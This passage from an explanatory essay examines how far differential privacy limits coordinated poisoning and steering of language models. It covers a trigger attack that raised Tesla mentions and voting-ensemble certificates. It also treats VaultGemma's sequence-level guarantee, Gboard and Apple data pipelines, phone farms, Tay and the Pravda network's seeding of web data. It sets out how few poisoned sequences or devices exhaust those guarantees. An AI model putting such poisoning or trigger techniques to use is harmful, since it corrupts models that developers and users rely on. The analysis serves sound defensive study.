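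The method did much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons using the PoisonBench method. In the most vulnerable case, the trigger raised mentions of Tesla by 49 percentage points in a single model and by 6 points in the combined system. The certificate doesn't account for this smaller effect, because the attack changed far more than nine comparisons. As with the PATE teachers, each model in the combined system may have had too little data to learn the trigger reliably.

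The voting method would give a much weaker guarantee on a contested question. If a developer divided the 520–480 example among 20 models at random, each would receive 50 comparisons. On average, about 11 models would receive a majority for A, 7 a majority for B and 2 a tie. With a lead of four votes, the method can certify the result against only one changed comparison.

### Attack or constituency

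A rater persuaded by a good argument can cast the same vote as a rater who was paid. Differential privacy limits the effect of both votes equally and can't distinguish them, so it can't show whether the 21 raters are attackers or a group with a legitimate claim on how the model behaves.

The theoretical papers avoid this problem by assuming that a true reward function exists and counting departures from it as corruption. People may not agree on any such function for a contested question about values, so the developer has to decide whose preferences should count.

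Information from outside the dataset can help distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence. Ratings from 21 accounts run by one person represent only that person's views. Somebody who rewards statements they know to be false, as in the coin-flip attack, isn't reporting a sincere preference. A secret trigger is also suspicious, because people who want to change how a model treats everyone don't need one. But secrecy isn't conclusive, since the job applicants in Solanki and colleagues' example use a hidden mark to seek better treatment. Coordination can also correct an imbalance among raters. If nearly all of them come from a few countries, 21 organized raters from elsewhere might bring the result closer to what the model's users want.

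The developer's choices affect how much a group can gain. In the worked example, training turned a 52% majority into a model that gave the majority's answer 69% of the time. If the developer instead trained the model to present both positions, 21 raters would gain much less by switching sides. Some training methods replace raters with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this leaves no preference labels to poison, but a program can't check which side of a disagreement about values is right.

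## What deployed private systems protect

Google and Apple run differentially private systems that learn from large numbers of people. In Google's models, the formal guarantee stops constraining a group once it controls between two and about thirty phones or pieces of text, depending on the model. A larger group still faces obstacles that have little to do with ε, such as the need for real phones, limits on how often each phone can take part, and the large number of honest users.

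### VaultGemma's guarantee, counted in sequences

For VaultGemma, Google promises ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under the group formula, a behaviour with a 1% chance in the clean model could have at most a 7.4% chance after one poisoned sequence and 55% after two. After three, the formula gives about 400%, so it guarantees practically no protection. For a behaviour with a one-in-a-million chance, the limit is 16% after six sequences and exceeds 100% after seven. After thirteen, the δ term alone exceeds 1, so the formula no longer limits any behaviour, however rare it was in the clean model.

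These numbers count distinct sequences, not the times that training uses them, because the promised ε already covers the whole training run.

Thirteen sequences hold roughly 10,000 words, but an author might need to write much less because repeated copies count separately. A single page of about 750 words would use up the guarantee for the one-in-a-million behaviour if it filled one sequence and entered the mixture the maximum seven times. The *VaultGemma* technical report describes filters for unsafe text and personal information, but it describes no cap on how much one author can supply and no check on who wrote a page.

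The accounting compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place. Each honest sequence that a group replaces with a poisoned one therefore counts as two steps in the formula, one to blank the old text and one to insert the new. For the behaviour that starts at 1%, the formula would stop providing a limit at the second replacement.

None of this shows that three or thirteen sequences could steer VaultGemma. The published noise level, batch size and number of steps may also support a tighter limit for groups than the simple formula gives. In the earlier toy calculation, it took about 240 sequences to stand out clearly from the noise, even when they were perfectly aligned, and the GPT-2 experiment with invented facts suggests that real text would be much less effective.

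An outside test gives some idea of how repeated text can affect VaultGemma, although it measured memorization, not steering. Google had given the model the first 50 tokens of about a million passages sampled from across its training data, and it never continued with the next 50. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose passages that a model was more likely to have memorized. Each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text, and had only one possible continuation there.

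VaultGemma reproduced 7.6% of these continuations exactly, compared with 10.9% for a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model trained by a similar recipe without privacy. So private training reduced memorization of widely copied text by about 30%, which is modest for a formal guarantee this strict. Nobody outside Google knows how many copies of each passage VaultGemma saw, so we can't infer from this result how many copies a group would need. Reciting a passage after seeing its first half is also a much narrower change than expressing a different opinion.

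### Guarantees for phones and for single reports

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, comes close to offering user-level DP. It trains small language models on what people type, to suggest the next word and correct mistakes. Apple uses local DP to count things like popular emojis. The table compares what the two companies have published.

| System | Unit | Published ε | Period covered | Cap on contributions | Check that contributors are real |
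|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma (2025) | 1,024-token sequence | 2 | One training run | None per author | None described |
| Gboard next-word models (2024) | Device | 0.994 to 13.69 | One training run | Varies; 2 of 2,000 rounds for the strictest | Android attestation, described in 2019 |
| Gboard English model (2026) | Device | None; about 4.1 by conversion | One training run | 3 rounds of 5,000 | None described |
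| Apple emoji counts (2017) | One report | 4 | Each report | 1 a day | None described |
| Apple word suggestions (2017) | One report | 4 | Each report | 2 a day | None described |
| Apple Genmoji prompts (2025) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | None described |

Comparing the ε values alone would be misleading. Apple's ε of 4 covers a single report from a phone that may send hundreds a year, while Gboard's values cover everything a phone contributes to one model.

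### How few phones exhaust Gboard's guarantee

Google says that it trains all of Gboard's neural next-word models with DP. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports more than 30 models, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and calls this user-level DP. The more technical *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) specifies that the unit is a device. Protecting a device is the same as protecting a user only if that user has just one device.

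Phones take part in training when they are idle, charging and on an unmetered network, so Google can't draw them at random as DP-SGD requires. It uses a related method, DP-FTRL, whose guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass in between. A timer on each phone makes it wait one to six days before taking part again. For the strictest model, Brazilian Portuguese, each phone could join at most two of 2,000 rounds over 14 days, and more than 12,000 phones took part in every round.

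The model for Portugal has the weakest guarantee. Google estimated that about 830,000 phones were available there, compared with 16.6 million in Brazil, and each phone could take part in up to eight of the 530 rounds.

Google states most of these guarantees in zero-concentrated DP, which uses a single number, ρ. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) reports ρ values from 0.0144 to 1.86 for Gboard. Because DP-FTRL adds Gaussian noise, the μ in the earlier, tighter group formula equals √(2ρ). The table applies that formula to a behaviour that has a 1% chance of occurring in the clean model.

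| Coordinated phones | Brazil, ρ = 0.0144 | English (2026), ρ = 0.215 | Portugal, ρ = 1.86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.7% | 35% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 16% | 94% |
| 5 | 7.0% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 86% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even Google's strictest published guarantee leaves little protection against 20 phones, though in practice honest users would vastly outnumber a group that small. Attackers in the Reddit simulation by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which also trained a next-word model, needed about 5% of the clients in a round. If the same share were enough for Gboard, a group would need around 41,500 phones in Portugal and 830,000 in Brazil. These figures are rough because the clipping and noise differ, but they show that speakers of a language with few users are worse off, both because their model has the weaker guarantee and because a group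 of any given size makes up a larger share of the data.

The guarantee also doesn't cover the first stage of training. Xu and colleagues start by training each model on public web pages without DP, so none of these limits apply to someone who plants text on the web.

### Genuine phones in the wrong hands

Participation is anonymous, so Google can't check a user's identity. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes a substitute called remote attestation, in which Android checks that the phone and the app are genuine. This should make extra identities much more expensive for an impostor, because each one requires a phone rather than just an email account. Remote attestation also helps enforce clipping, which the phones perform for the two models that Xu and colleagues trained with secure aggregation.

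Attestation doesn't protect against people who use real phones as intended but type whatever an organizer tells them to. Bonawitz and colleagues mention "content farms using uncompromised phones to steer a model" as a possible concern and say they do not address it.

The older system may even have favoured such a farm. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that the system was more likely to select phones that were available often or at unpopular times, as a rack of phones left permanently on charge would be. In one training run for Japanese, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed.

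Daly and colleagues describe a replacement that Google now uses in production. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it once. The data can be decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a server that runs approved programs and hides the data they process from the operator. Google publishes the programs, and each phone checks that the approved programs appear in a public log before it uploads anything. This is also a form of attestation, but it lets phones verify the server and doesn't let the server verify the phones.

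The new design removes some of an attacker's options. A hostile phone can no longer send an arbitrary change to the model, because the server computes the update from the uploaded text and clips it. The phone also can't gain extra turns by ignoring its timer, because the program spreads participation evenly over all the uploads, which numbered 17.8 million for the Japanese model after about six days of collection. A phone farm would therefore get no more than roughly its proportional share of influence.

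The privacy guarantee improved too. An English model trained this way had ρ = 0.215 (ε of about 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰), compared with ρ = 0.641 (ε of about 7.5 at the same δ) for the model then in production. People typed about equally well with both.

Encryption also prevents Google's staff from reading the uploads to look for organized campaigns. A filter could run inside the protected environment, though Daly and colleagues don't describe one for this purpose. Google tests new models on live users before release, measuring things such as typing speed and how often people correct a suggestion. Those tests would catch a model that was worse overall, but they could easily miss one that recommended a particular brand after a particular phrase.

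### Apple's counts and who can inflate them

Under local DP, a dishonest contributor can leave out the noise that Apple's phones are supposed to add, but how much this helps depends on the settings. In Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, an emoji report is a string of 1,024 bits, one of which stands for the chosen emoji. At ε = 4, the phone flips each bit with a probability of 11.9%. After the correction for noise, a dishonest report that always sets the chosen emoji's bit counts as about 1.16 votes for that emoji, while an honest report counts as one on average, so the correction hardly amplifies a lie at this setting.

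But a dishonest report could also promote more than a hundred emojis at once. An honest report contains about 123 ones, nearly all of them noise, so a liar could choose that many bits to set and still send a report with a normal number of ones.

Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, which covers features up to iOS 11, gives the published limits. A phone sends at most one emoji report and two word-suggestion reports a day, both at ε = 4, and one report a day on which types of health data its user edits, at ε = 2. These caps limit a phone's daily influence but not its total influence over time. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), an independent analysis of an early version, found that the overall privacy loss per device might have no upper limit.

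The phone applies the daily cap itself, and Apple's servers discard the information that would link several reports to one sender. This protects honest users, but it also makes it hard for Apple to notice afterwards that one device has sent a thousand reports. Apple may reject fake devices in ways it hasn't described.

In 2025, Apple said it applies similar methods to its newer AI features. For Genmoji, which draws custom emojis from text, Apple sets the noise so that it can discover a term only if hundreds of people use it. Apple chose this threshold for privacy, but it also roughly indicates how many people would have to coordinate to get a term noticed. A group that sends false reports without adding the noise might need fewer people. Google has a comparable system for finding new words that people type. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (Sun, Kairouz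 and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stricter central guarantee for that system, ε = 0.315 for US English.

A group that got its term noticed would gain little control over Apple's models. Apple says it uses popular Genmoji requests to evaluate and improve its models, but does not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. For email features, it generates a range of artificial messages and has phones report which ones most resemble their owner's recent mail. The messages selected most often then shape the data Apple uses for training and testing. A coordinated group could make messages about tennis look more common than they are, but it could not write the messages. Letting contributors choose only among Apple's own texts probably limits steering more than the noise does.

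### Tay

The best-known case of users steering a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Microsoft promised on its website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours, Tay was posting racist and political abuse. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research wrote that they had exploited a vulnerability.

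eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay first parroted what users wrote and later generated offensive posts of its own. The difference is important here because a bot can repeat a message without learning anything from it. Differential privacy could have limited only what Tay learned through training, and neither account establishes how much of the abuse came from that. Tay shows that a group can organize quickly to corrupt a public chatbot, but it isn't a documented attack on a privately trained model.

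### The Pravda network

The Pravda network has operated for much longer. Its roughly 150 websites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, concluded that the sites were probably meant more for AI systems than for human readers.

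Such pages can affect a chatbot through its training data or through a web search it runs while answering a question. Private training does not change the effect of pages found by search, because the model reads them without being trained on them. The developer can stop the chatbot from finding these pages at any time by blocking the sites.

Much of the early alarm came from a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, in which chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a 2025 study in the *Misinformation Review*, found a much lower rate. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, often with a warning. The researchers criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing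 its full method, and counting some answers that had flagged the claim as disinformation.

Nearly all the citations appeared in answers to very specific questions that reputable outlets had not covered. The researchers call such gaps data voids and consider them a better explanation than deliberate manipulation. But both explanations could be true, since a propagandist could look for gaps to fill. A data void also resembles the rare trigger in the training experiments, because in both cases there is almost no honest text to offset the planted text.

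The evidence on training is weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny fraction of the archive, which adds roughly two billion pages with each release, and developers filter it before using it. DFRLab predicts that the material will almost certainly skew future models. It could not test this because the large open model it examined, Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most of the Pravda pages existed.

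DFRLab tested older propaganda on the same model. Given the opening of a 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from the main site of another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced nothing from that operation, so being in the archive is not enough for text to get into a model.

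Llama 3.1 isn't known to have been trained privately, so its recall of the RT article isn't direct evidence about DP. But a guarantee like VaultGemma's would have given little assurance. If all 17 copies had entered the training data, they would have counted as at least 17 separate units, and the guarantee no longer limits any behaviour at thirteen. A developer could more simply delete duplicates before training, but this wouldn't stop a group that reworded its message each time.
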